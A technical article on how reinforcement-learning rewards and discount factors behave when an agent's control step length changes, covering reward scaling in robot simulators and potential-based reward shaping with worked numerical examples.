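# How Rewards and Discounting Behave When an Agent's Timescale Changes

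## How rewards and discounts depend on the length of a step

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in a high total of numerical rewards. The designer defines the task mostly through a reward, which the program receives after each action, and a discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Both are usually set per step, which is one round of observing and acting. But a step can be almost any length. One robot arm acts ten times a second and another five hundred times. For a language model, a step may be a single token (a word or a piece of one) or a whole reply. If the step length changes but the reward and discount factor stay the same, the program can learn to do something different.

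### States, policies and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The learner, or agent, observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. A policy gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state.

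Since rewards keep arriving, comparing two policies takes a single score. The usual one is the return, a discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Only the present reward counts when γ is 0, and all rewards count equally when γ is 1. Setting γ to 1 works for a task that ends, but it can make the sum infinite for one that doesn't. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) define two further quantities from the return in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial for control engineers and machine-learning researchers. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from s if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The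 advantage of an action is Q minus V, which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average.

As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks ahead 1/(1−γ) steps, a distance called the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and a reward exactly 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its undiscounted value, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

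Changing the discount factor alone can change which option an agent prefers. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give two small examples. In the first, the agent can have 10 now or 200 four steps later. The later reward has a discounted value of 200γ⁴, which is 5.12 at γ = 0.4 and 12.5 at γ = 0.5, so the agent switches to waiting somewhere between those values. The second example shows that lengthening the horizon does not always shift choices in the same direction. The agent can take 10 at once or follow a path with rewards of 0, 50 and −50. The path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range the agent takes the 10 because it discounts the 50 too heavily, and above it the agent takes the 10 because the later loss cancels most of the gain.

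### From seconds to steps

Nothing so far mentions time. The physical world runs in seconds, however, and Doya (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space*, wrote the return for continuous systems directly, as an integral. In the notation of Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, it is

G = ∫ γ^t r(t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

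The integral looks like the discrete sum, but the units have changed. Time t is in seconds, γ is the discount per second, and r(t) is a rate, in points of reward per second. (Doya writes the discount as e^(−t/τ), where τ is a time constant in seconds. This is the same curve with γ = e^(−1/τ).) Because the integral doesn't contain a step length, it is a useful common standard for comparing a fast agent with a slow one.

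Suppose the agent acts once every δt seconds. Step k starts at time kδt, which has weight γ^(kδt) = (γ^δt)^k in the integral. An agent that counts in steps multiplies by one fixed factor per step, so **its per-step discount must be γ^δt, the per-second discount raised to the power of the step length**. Two half-length steps then discount a reward by the same amount as one full step.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on reward models for robot manipulation, derives exponential discounting from one requirement, that the extra discount for waiting a bit longer should not depend on how long one has already waited. If D(t) is the weight of a reward at delay t, this means D(t+s) = D(t)D(s), and the only continuous solutions have the form e^(−λt). Any other curve, such as the hyperbolic ones that psychologists fit to human behavior, fails the requirement and so has no single per-step discount factor.

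The rule for rewards comes from the same integral. Over one step the agent collects the area under r(t) for δt seconds. If the rate barely changes in that time, the area is r·δt. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes its continuous-time decision process in just this way, with a controller that receives r(x, a)·h over a short interval h. Putting the two rules together:

G ≈ r₀δt + γ^δt · r₁δt + γ^(2δt) · r₂δt + …

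De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the discounted sum of rewards as a Riemann sum, which approximates the area under a curve with thin rectangles. As the rectangles get thinner, the sum approaches the integral, and Tallec and colleagues prove that the value function also converges, given some smoothness. If the rewards are not multiplied by the step length δt, the sum does not converge, because ten times as many steps would add up to ten times the reward for the same second of behaviour.

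Both rules are slightly idealised. Discounting continues during a step, so the exact reward for a constant rate r is r(1−γ^δt)/(−ln γ). With a discount of 0.9 per second and steps of a tenth of a second, this is half a percent less than r·δt. De Asis and Sutton point out another small mismatch. In robot environments, the reward normally arrives at the end of the step, but the standard return gives the first reward full weight, as if it had arrived at the start. Every reward is therefore weighted too heavily by a factor of 1/γ^δt. This factor doesn't affect decisions when all steps have the same length, because it is the same for every reward, but it can when step lengths vary.

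### One now or two later

People often copy a discount factor from one system to another without changing it. With γ = 0.99 per step, the horizon is 100 steps, which lasts 10 seconds at 10 steps a second but only 2 seconds at 50 steps a second. In general, with steps of δt seconds, the horizon is δt/(1−γ) seconds, so if γ stays fixed, the horizon approaches zero as δt does. Tallec and colleagues describe such an agent as increasingly short-sighted.

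Now give the agent a choice between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 in five seconds.

| Steps per second | Discount per step | Horizon | Steps in 5 s | Present worth of the 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 10 s | 50 | 2 × 0.99^50 ≈ 1.21 | wait |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2 s | 250 | 2 × 0.99^250 ≈ 0.16 | take the 1 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 10 s | 250 | 2 × 0.998^250 ≈ 1.21 | wait |

The last row uses the conversion rule. The new step is a fifth as long as the old one, so the new discount is 0.99^0.2 ≈ 0.998. This small change in the discount is enough to change the result. With a discount of 0.99, the agent will wait up to about 69 steps for a doubled reward, which is nearly 7 seconds at the slow rate but only about 1.4 seconds at the fast one.

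Shorter steps can also make an agent take a path it used to avoid. With γ at 0.8, the earlier path that gives a reward of 50 and then −50 was worth 8, less than the sure 10. If each step is cut in half and γ stays at 0.8, the rewards come at the same moments but after twice as many steps. The path is then worth 50 × 0.8² − 50 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 11.5, so the agent takes it.

A discount factor is therefore hard to interpret without its unit of time. De Asis and Sutton use a discount of 0.5 per second in some of their tests. For a robot that samples every 30 milliseconds, this is about 0.98 per step, which is far less short-sighted than 0.5 per step would be. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a discount of 1 − 1/6300 per step for OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. This gives a horizon of 6,300 steps. Sixteen steps take 2.1 seconds of game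 time, so the horizon is a little under 14 minutes, in a game that lasts 40 minutes on average. If the system had acted four times as often with the same discount, its horizon would have been about three and a half minutes.

A horizon can be held constant in more than one way, and the methods give different discounts when steps are long. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, trained controllers for a simulated engine in which detonation waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. The time between decisions ranged from 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time. They set γ = 1 − δt/T, with T = 10, so that the horizon formula gives exactly 10 time units for any step length, and this trained better than one fixed γ. Doya gives the same expression as an approximation to e^(−δt/τ). With τ = 10, both give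 0.975 for the shortest steps. For steps of 8 units, the approximation gives 0.2 and the exponential gives 0.45, so the approximation gives a reward one step away less than half the weight that the exponential does. The exponential is the right choice if the aim is to keep the same preferences between the same physical outcomes when the step length changes.

### Rate rewards and one-off rewards

Only rewards that build up over time should be multiplied by δt. A reward for each second a robot stays upright is a rate reward. A reward for reaching a goal, or a penalty for falling over, is a one-off reward, given once for the event however long a step is. *ChronosPerseus* (2022) separates the two in its definition of reward for a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which actions can take different lengths of time. One term is a lump sum that the agent receives as soon as it acts.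 The other is a rate, integrated with discounting for as long as the system stays in its state. Doya's formulas lead to the same distinction. A unit impulse of reward at time t₀ has the value e^(−(t₀−t)/τ) at an earlier time t, whatever the step length.

Rate rewards and one-off rewards can look the same in code, because both are numbers returned after a step. Designers of a pole-balancing task can give +1 for every step the pole stays up, which is a rate reward, or −1 when it falls, which is a one-off reward. A reward of −1 for every step spent in a maze is also a rate reward. A simple test is to imagine the same minute of behaviour cut into twice as many steps. If the total reward doubles, the reward needs the factor δt. A reward for the distance covered during each step doesn't need it, because shorter steps cover less distance.

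If a designer multiplies all rewards by δt, including one-off rewards, and every step is the same length, the return of every possible behaviour changes by the same positive factor. In the choice between 1 now and 2 later, a δt of 0.2 changes the returns from 1 and 1.21 to 0.2 and 0.242, so the agent still waits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves all preferences between certain outcomes and between gambles over different courses of events.

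Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor doesn't change which behavior is best, so it can't correct for a change in step length. For example, a robot might earn 1 for each step it stays on its feet and a one-off 50 for going through a door, which ends the episode. The door is right in front of it, three seconds remain, and there is no discounting. At 10 steps a second, staying put earns 30, so the robot should take the door, but at 50 steps a second staying put earns 150, so it should stay. Multiplying every reward by 0.2 to make up for the shorter step gives 30 for staying and 10 for the door, so the robot should still stay. Multiplying only the reward for staying on its feet by 0.2 restores the original comparison, 30 against 50. That reward needs converting even in a task with no discounting, where the discount itself needs no conversion because γ = 1 and 1 to any power is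 1.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant factor can do harm when the algorithm also uses an entropy bonus. Many algorithms add this bonus to the reward to keep the policy somewhat random, so that the agent goes on exploring. Skalse and colleagues show that scaling the rewards can change the policy these algorithms produce. The size of the bonus is fixed, so shrinking the rewards makes randomness relatively more attractive. A per-step entropy bonus behaves like any other per-step term. If the step gets shorter and the designer scales the rewards but not the bonus, the agent will act more randomly.

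### Objective, abilities and learning

If a robot behaves differently after someone halves its time step, one possible explanation is that its objective has changed. The arithmetic above shows how the same physical course of events can then score differently relative to the alternatives. One can check for this without training anything, by listing a few possible behaviours and computing their returns under both step lengths. If the behaviours rank differently, the objective has changed.

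Even with a perfectly converted reward and discount, a slower agent cannot do everything a faster one can, because it cannot react to what happens in the middle of a step. The appendix to *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that holding each action for k basic steps can never raise the best achievable value, since a policy that is free to change its action at every step can also choose to repeat it. In a state where the right play is one action followed at once by a different one, being stuck with the first for just two steps can reduce the value by 2γR/(1−γ), where R is the size of the largest reward. No series of mistakes from the second step onwards could reduce it by more. The paper constructs this example as a worst case, and the loss may be tiny in a system that changes slowly. Still, *Simultaneously Updating All Persistence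 Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is right to describe a change of frequency as a deep modification of the decision process itself.

The shortest step the hardware allows is not always the best choice. Deciding more often can only improve the best available policy, but the agent still has to learn a good one, and step length affects that learning. Doya noted that fine steps require more memory and many more trials. Methods that learn Q face a more serious problem, because an action that lasts only δt changes the return by an amount of order δt. This scaling also affects the guarantees in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026).

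In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) came close to isolating the learning effect. They trained agents to make a simulated arm reach for a target in episodes of 2.4 seconds. They kept the physics engine's step at 2 milliseconds, since changing it can alter how the simulated world behaves, and let the agent act every 4 to 64 milliseconds, repeating its last action in between. They scored every agent on its undiscounted return, so the discount inside the algorithm was only an aid to learning. With its usual settings, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learned well at the default step length but ended with a return near zero at 4 milliseconds. One likely reason, unrelated to discounting, is that PPO learns from batches of a fixed number of steps, so when steps are short, a batch covers less time and holds less information.

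Farrahi and Mahmood then applied the conversion rule to γ, and to a second per-step decay parameter in the algorithm, starting from 0.99 at 16 milliseconds. This made the fast agents worse, although by the argument about objectives it should have helped them, since without the conversion their horizon at 4 milliseconds was only 0.4 seconds of a 2.4-second task. The suggested explanation is that a longer horizon in steps brings more samples into each estimate of how to improve the policy, which makes the estimate noisier. For steps longer than 16 milliseconds, however, converting γ worked better than leaving it alone. Their final recipe converts the discount when the step grows and keeps the old value when the step shrinks. This makes no sense as a statement of the agent's objective, but it worked as a setting for the learning algorithm on this task and in tests on two others.

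The rule for rewards has had similar results. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) tested it on control tasks and a trading task with steps of uneven length, multiplying each reward by the time that had passed. In most cases, this scaling hurt performance or made no difference. The paper suggests that it distorts the learning signal and adds variance. This result is harder to interpret because the multiplier varies when steps are uneven, so scaling also changed how much each reward counted relative to the others. The comparison therefore mixes a change in the objective with a change in learning.

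All these effects occur in the detonation engine. The controller sets the fuel pressure in 16 segments around the ring, and a single wave circles the ring in about 3.7 time units. If an action lasts 8 units, the wave passes every segment twice while the pressures stay fixed, so the controller cannot treat one part of the wave differently from another. If an action lasts a quarter of a unit, it can, but then 40 decisions fit inside the horizon of 10 units, and the algorithm has to determine which of them deserves credit for what followed. Holme and colleagues eased this conflict by attaching the pressure pattern to a frame that moves with the waves. Controllers trained this way learned more reliably and coped with a wider range of step lengths, though present-day injectors could not produce such a pattern. Under simpler versions of the reward, some policies produced waves that looked regular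 at the end of each action but were irregular in between. Checking only the end of a long action missed these problems, so the final reward measures stability over the entire action.

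## Robot simulators that multiply every reward by the step length

Engineers who train walking robots in simulation can let a framework convert the rewards. A framework is a library that simulates thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, computes their rewards and passes these to a learning algorithm. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used this approach to cut training time by orders of magnitude and still produced a policy usable on a real robot. Isaac Lab, mjlab and LeggedGym-Ex (a descendant of legged_gym, that paper's code) all multiply rewards by the step length. They apply this to one-off rewards as well as rate rewards, so the penalty for a fall shrinks when the robot acts more often.

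### From weights to rewards

In these simulators, the physics engine advances in very short increments, and the policy picks a new action only once every few increments. In an example from mjlab's source code, the physics increment is 2 milliseconds and the policy acts every tenth increment, which gives a step of 20 milliseconds, or 50 actions a second. The step length δt in the reward is this 20 milliseconds. Having the policy act every fifth increment instead would halve δt without changing the physics increment.

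The designer writes the reward as a list of terms, each with a function and a weight. At every step, the framework multiplies each function's value by its weight and the step length δt, then sums the results. *Deep Dive*, a set of notes on mjlab's code, works through a case with δt = 0.02. A velocity-tracking function returns 0.8 and has weight 1, so it adds 0.016. A torque function returns 100 and has weight −0.0002, so it subtracts 0.0004. The total reward for the step is 0.0156.

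A weight is therefore an amount of reward per second. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* advises users to set weights as if a step lasted one second, and describes the resulting rewards as independent of the timestep. Isaac Lab's documentation says only that the scaling is meant to keep the terms balanced with respect to the chosen step. mjlab's *Rewards* makes a stronger claim, that the expected return per episode is the same at 50 steps a second as at 200. That is true for the same behaviour if every term is a rate reward, but not if the terms include a fall penalty. A penalty of weight −200 takes 4 points off an episode at 50 steps a second and 1 point at 200.

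Only mjlab has a documented switch for the multiplication. The multiplication is on by default, and the switch covers the whole environment, so a designer cannot use it to exempt the fall penalty alone. The source code recommends turning the multiplication off for algorithms that expect unscaled rewards, such as hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the outcome as if it had been the goal. This is a recommendation about learning rather than one-off rewards. Isaac Lab's reward manager has no argument for disabling the multiplication, and individual reward terms have no such setting either. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.managers.manager_term_cfg* gives each term a function, parameters and a weight. LeggedGym-Ex multiplies all non-zero weights by δt at startup, including the termination weight.

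Isaac Lab has a second kind of environment, called direct, in which the programmer writes the reward function as ordinary code. Isaac Lab's *Task Design Workflows* shows the same pole-balancing task, Cartpole, in both forms. Both use the same weights: 1 for being alive, −2 for terminating, −1 times the square of the pole's angle, and two small penalties on speed. Only the manager-based version multiplies the terms by δt.

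At 60 steps a second, every reward in the direct version is thus 60 times as large. Multiplying every reward by the same factor does not change which behaviour is best, so with the same discount and the same rules for ending an episode, the two versions rank behaviours the same way at every step length. In both, the penalty for terminating equals the reward for two steps of being alive, which last a thirtieth of a second at 60 steps a second and a sixtieth at 120.

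The automatic factor does less than its documentation suggests. It doesn't change the proportions between the terms, which are right if all the terms are rate rewards and wrong if some are one-off rewards. It does keep the overall scale steady, so a second of good walking earns the same number of points at any control frequency. This makes training curves easier to compare and avoids changing the size of the rewards the learning algorithm receives.

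### What happens to each term

If a robot moves exactly the same way but the controller's steps are half as long, the total from each kind of term changes as follows.

| Term | Total with the factor δt | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking, torque, staying alive | unchanged | doubles |
| Fall penalty, reward at touchdown | halves | unchanged |
| Squared change between successive actions, smooth motion | falls to a quarter | halves |
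| Squared change in that change, smooth motion | falls to a sixteenth | falls to an eighth |

Every entry in the last column is twice its neighbour, which is why the factor cannot repair the balance between rows.

The terms in the first row describe a condition at one moment. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, the tracking term is exp(−error²/σ²), where the error is the gap between the commanded and actual velocity. The term equals 1 for perfect tracking and falls towards 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by σ. The torque term adds up squared joint torques, and the survival term is 1 unless the robot has just failed. Multiplying each by δt and summing approximates an integral over time, as it should. The approximation can be crude for brief events because mjlab computes the reward only after the last physics increment of a step. It either counts a 5-millisecond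 torque spike as if it had lasted the full 20 milliseconds or misses it.

A fall, by contrast, makes the termination function return 1 on a single step, however long that step is. Rewards for footwork can come once per event or at every step, even under nearly the same name. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, which reproduces Isaac Lab's reward code for the humanoid robot H1, contains two functions for time spent with a foot in the air. The first gives a reward once, at touchdown, based on how much the foot's time in the air exceeded a threshold. The second is for two-legged robots and gives a reward at every step while exactly one foot is on the ground. H1 uses the second, which is a rate reward and converts correctly. A robot trained with the first would get half as much reward for long strides if its control frequency doubled.

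The smoothness penalties fit neither type. Isaac Lab's penalty on action changes squares the difference between one action and the next. If the actions follow a smooth curve, halving the step halves each difference and quarters its square. The number of steps doubles, but the δt multiplying each penalty halves, so these two effects cancel and the total also falls to a quarter. mjlab also offers a penalty that squares the change between successive differences. Halving the step quarters that change, so the total penalty falls to a sixteenth. A faster controller is therefore penalized much less for the same quick, smooth movement.

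Dividing the difference by δt before squaring it would fix this, since the penalty would then depend on how much the action changes per second, and the objective would stay constant when the step length changed. But this fix could penalize exploration more heavily. Many learning algorithms explore by adding fresh random noise to each action, and this noise doesn't shrink when steps get shorter. With the corrected penalty, halving the step would quadruple the penalty per second for noise of the same size.

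### The robot that prefers to fall

The H1 task has a fall penalty of weight −200. Its two tracking terms have weight 1 each, so perfect tracking earns 2 points a second. If the step length is 0.02 seconds, as in the example in mjlab's source code, and the discount is 0.99 per step, the horizon is 100 steps, or 2 seconds, and a fall subtracts 200 × 0.02 = 4 points.

Suppose a robot is doing so badly that its penalties exceed its rewards by 1.5 points a second, with no prospect of improvement. Falling would end the episode and stop these losses, but it carries a penalty of 4. If the robot stays up, it loses 0.03 points per step, for a discounted total of 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3. This is less than 4, so the robot should stay up. The table shows what happens when it acts twice as often.

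| Step length | Discount per step | Horizon | Cost of staying up | Cost of falling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.99 | 2 s | 3 | 4 | stay up |
| 0.01 s | 0.995 | 2 s | 3 | 2 | fall |
| 0.01 s | 0.99 | 1 s | 1.5 | 2 | stay up |

In the second row, the engineer has converted the discount correctly, and the robot now prefers to fall. The robot stays up in the third row, where the engineer forgot to convert the discount, because both penalties have halved and the two errors cancel.

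The third row shows the result of changing only the number of physics increments per action. The framework scales the rewards by the new δt, but the discount stays the same because it usually sits in a separate configuration file for the learning algorithm. Isaac Lab's *Modifying an existing Direct RL Environment* suggests that the same learning configuration will very likely work after minimal changes to a task. An engineer who later corrected the shortened horizon would expose the error in the fall penalty.

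The cancellation also depends on the loss continuing at a constant rate forever, with no duration fixed in seconds. Suppose the robot has stumbled and will lose 4 points a second for one second, then nothing. At the original settings, recovering from the stumble loses about 3.2 points after discounting and falling loses 4, so the robot should recover. With steps of 0.01 seconds and the discount still at 0.99, recovering loses about 2.5 points and falling loses 2, so the same two errors now make falling the better choice.

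A robot that already walks well has no reason to fall on purpose, since it would lose its future rewards and incur the penalty, but the size of the penalty affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a careful gait is worth 3 over the horizon, and a faster gait is worth 4 but has probability p of causing an immediate fall. With a fall penalty of F, the faster gait is better if 4(1 − p) − pF > 3, or p < 1/(4 + F). Doubling the control frequency halves the penalty, so if F drops from 4 to 2, the limit on p rises from 1/8 to 1/6. A moderately riskier gait then becomes worthwhile, and someone watching the robot might attribute the change to its quicker reactions.

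H1's −200 is large compared with the weights of −1 to −10 that LeggedGym-Ex lists as typical for a termination penalty. At 0.02 seconds per step, those weights produce a penalty of 0.02 to 0.2 points. If velocity tracking has a weight of 1, a robot that tracks its commanded velocity perfectly makes up for that penalty in one to ten steps. The advice to choose weights as if a step lasted one second is misleading for this term, because a termination never lasts a second.

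LeggedGym-Ex has another safeguard, however. Its *legged robot config* uses only positive rewards by default and gives termination a weight of zero. The code adds up the reward terms for each step and replaces any negative total with zero. Staying up therefore never lowers the robot's total reward, so the robot never gains by falling, whatever the step length. But a robot whose total for a step is far below zero receives the same reward as one just below zero, so it gets no immediate credit for a small improvement.

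### Survival bonuses and time penalties

Without the factor δt, the opposite error seems to occur. When the step gets shorter, the fall penalty stays the same, but the total from a survival bonus given at every step grows with the number of steps. Isaac Lab's direct Humanoid task has an alive reward of 2, a death cost of −1 and 60 steps a second. If the code adds the alive reward at every step, as Cartpole's does, the robot gets 120 points a second for staying up, or up to 1,800 over a 15-second episode. At 120 steps a second, the same settings would give 240 points a second.

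The death cost of 1 hardly matters in either case, since it equals half the survival bonus for one step. The loss of future bonuses deters the robot from falling. Doubling the bonus per second matters more when the task also has a large fixed reward for finishing, like the 50 points for going through the door in the earlier example.

A time penalty creates the opposite incentive, to end a task by failing it. Suppose a wheeled robot loses 1 point per step, earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 20 for driving off the edge of its platform. Either event ends the episode. The goal is six seconds away, the edge is right beside the robot, and there is no discounting. At 10 steps a second, the robot loses 60 points on the way to the goal and finishes with 40, so it should go to the goal. At 30 steps a second, it would lose 180 points on the way and finish with −80, so it should drive off the edge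 and lose only 20.

Moving this robot to a framework that multiplies every reward by δt would not correct its behavior, because scaling all rewards by the same factor does not change its choices. With or without this scaling, the time penalty is too large relative to the goal reward. The fix is again to multiply only the time penalty by δt.

Even a correctly converted penalty can be too small. Isaac Lab's *Creating a Manager-Based RL Environment* describes a Cartpole task with 60 steps a second, which ends early only if the cart moves more than 3 metres from the centre. The survival bonus is 1 point a second. When the pole hangs straight down, it is π radians from upright, and the squared-angle penalty is about 9.9 points a second, for a net loss of 8.9. The penalty for driving the cart out of bounds is only 2/60, or about 0.03 points. A cart that cannot swing its pole back up should therefore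 leave as fast as possible. A penalty of the full 2 points wouldn't change this much, because the cart would lose that many by staying in bounds for less than a quarter of a second. To keep the cart in bounds, the designer would have to compare the penalty with the worst loss the robot could escape by leaving, and then fix it in points per event.

### Repairs and evidence

A designer can correct a one-off term by dividing its weight by δt, which cancels the framework's multiplication. A fall that should subtract 4 points needs a weight of −200 at 0.02 seconds, −400 at 0.01 and −800 at 0.005. Dividing inside the term's own function is safer than typing these numbers by hand, because someone could change the step and forget to update the weight. Isaac Lab allows this, since a term's function can read the current step length from the environment, as the touchdown function already does to detect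 new contacts. In mjlab, the designer can also switch the scaling off and multiply only the rate rewards by δt. A direct environment likewise needs only that multiplication, because the framework takes what Isaac Lab's *Creating a Direct Workflow RL Environment* calls the reward buffer directly from the programmer's function.

The falling-robot example calculates which behavior the rewards favor, but a trained robot might not behave that way. A learning algorithm may never discover that falling earns more reward, or may learn to walk so early in training that the preference for falling hardly matters. User reports show how hard it is to separate the effects of the rewards from those of the learning process. In *How to deal with the effect of episode_length_s and roll_out*, celestialdr4g0n described a reaching task with a penalty for holding the robot's hand at the wrong angle. Lengthening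 the episodes made the robot concentrate too much on the angle, and so did collecting more steps before each policy update. Neither setting changes the control frequency or the reward weights. The number of steps per update isn't part of the objective, so at least that effect points to the learning process. Farrahi and Mahmood did vary the control frequency, but they used an arm that cannot fall, so their experiment doesn't test this example.

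A direct test would train H1 in two pairs of runs, each comparing steps of 0.02 and 0.01 seconds with the discount converted. The first pair would keep the fall penalty at −200, and the second would raise it to −400 for the shorter step. If only the first pair differed in how often the robots fell, the penalty would be responsible. The test should count falls directly, using Isaac Lab's termination manager, which reports them for each cause. The logged reward for falling would be a poor substitute. For example, mjlab multiplies each term by δt and divides it by the episode length in seconds before logging it, so halving the step halves the logged penalty even if the robot falls just as often.

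## Bonuses for progress and the bicycle that rode in circles

A robot that earns a reward only for reaching a distant goal may never reach it by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards for getting closer, a practice called reward shaping. The designer only wants the extra rewards to speed up learning, but they count towards the return like any others and can change which behaviour is best.

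Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. According to their account, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes, the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On one side of each circle it was heading for the goal and collecting reward, and the return leg cost nothing. (Retellings have changed the story a little. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the bicycle makes small circles near the goal.)

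Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last. Each move along the row earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. The agent can then gain 1 each time it goes forward and back, and can repeat this forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move back, the round trip earns −2, as it did originally.

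### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, extended this repair to discounted tasks. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. A step from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. To see what this does to the return, add up the bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the usual discounting:

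[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Later potentials cancel in the same way, so after T steps only γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence this amount, because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same constant, so the best policy doesn't change.

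Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses. The proof only guarantees that looping can't raise the total. The action value Q(s, a) and the state value V(s) both fall by Φ(s), so the advantage of every action stays the same. Other bonuses can be harmless in particular tasks, but apart from rescaling the reward, only Ng and colleagues' form is safe whatever the environment's dynamics.

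*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the total discounted shaping reward over an episode of H steps as γ^H·Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). This total depends on where the agent finishes, and the usual fix is to set the potential Φ of every terminal state to zero.

When these conditions are met, shaping affects only learning. In simple tabular Q-learning, it has the same effect as starting the agent's estimates at Φ(s) instead of zero. This effect can be large, and it isn't always good. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) added a constant to all non-terminal potentials, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. In Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, constants that raised the reward per step left the agent with a score near zero, while zero or negative shifts helped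 it learn faster than with no shaping. A likely reason is that raising the reward per step requires large negative potentials, so ending the episode brings a large immediate bonus. Müller and Kudenko saw something similar in a grid maze, where in some runs the agent kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

The proof doesn't require the potential to be accurate, so designers can take it from an unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets potentials from a model that handles images and text, and keeps improving them during training. Updating the potentials is safe if the bonuses use the potential each state had when the agent visited it, because the terms then still cancel. Errors in the discount matter more than errors in the potential.

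### When the bonus and the return use different discounts

The proof uses γ in two places, inside the bonus and as the weight on later rewards. In software these can be two separate numbers. Suppose an engineer shortens the step and converts the return's discount to γ_new, but the bonus still contains γ_old. The bonus then splits into two parts:

γ_old·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ_new·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_old − γ_new)Φ(s′)

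The part in brackets cancels along the path as before. The other part is an extra reward on every step that depends on the state the agent has reached. If the step becomes ten times shorter, a discount of 0.99 becomes about 0.999, so the extra reward is −0.009Φ(s′), a penalty that grows with the potential.

An agent that climbs to a high potential Φ receives a one-time bonus, then a small penalty for every step it stays there. If the bonus uses a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 1% of Φ per step. When the return also uses 0.99, the penalties for staying there forever have a total discounted value of Φ, which offsets the initial bonus. When the return uses 0.999, future penalties count for much more, and the total rises to 0.01Φ/0.001 = 10Φ.

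To see how this changes a decision, suppose an agent can either stay at potential 0 and earn nothing, or move in one step to a place with potential 10 and remain there, earning a real reward of 0.05 per step. The return's discount is 0.999, so the real rewards are worth 0.05/0.001 = 50.

| Bonus | On arrival | Each later step | Discounted total | Total with the real rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
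| 0.999Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 9.99 | −0.01 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 9.9 | −0.1 | −90 | −40 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The matching bonus in the first row leaves the real value of 50 unchanged. In the second row, the old discount turns a gain of 50 into a loss of 40, so the agent should avoid a place the designer marked as promising.

Negative potentials cause trouble too. Let Φ be minus the distance to a goal, and suppose the agent is 10 metres away. If the bonus uses a discount of 0.99 and the return uses 0.999, the agent earns 0.1 per step for standing still, or 100 in total. Reaching the goal earns a bonus of only 10, even if the agent can get there in one step, so the reward at the goal would have to be more than 90 to make going there better than standing still. With matching discounts, standing still and reaching the goal both earn a total bonus of 10, so even a small reward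 at the goal is enough.

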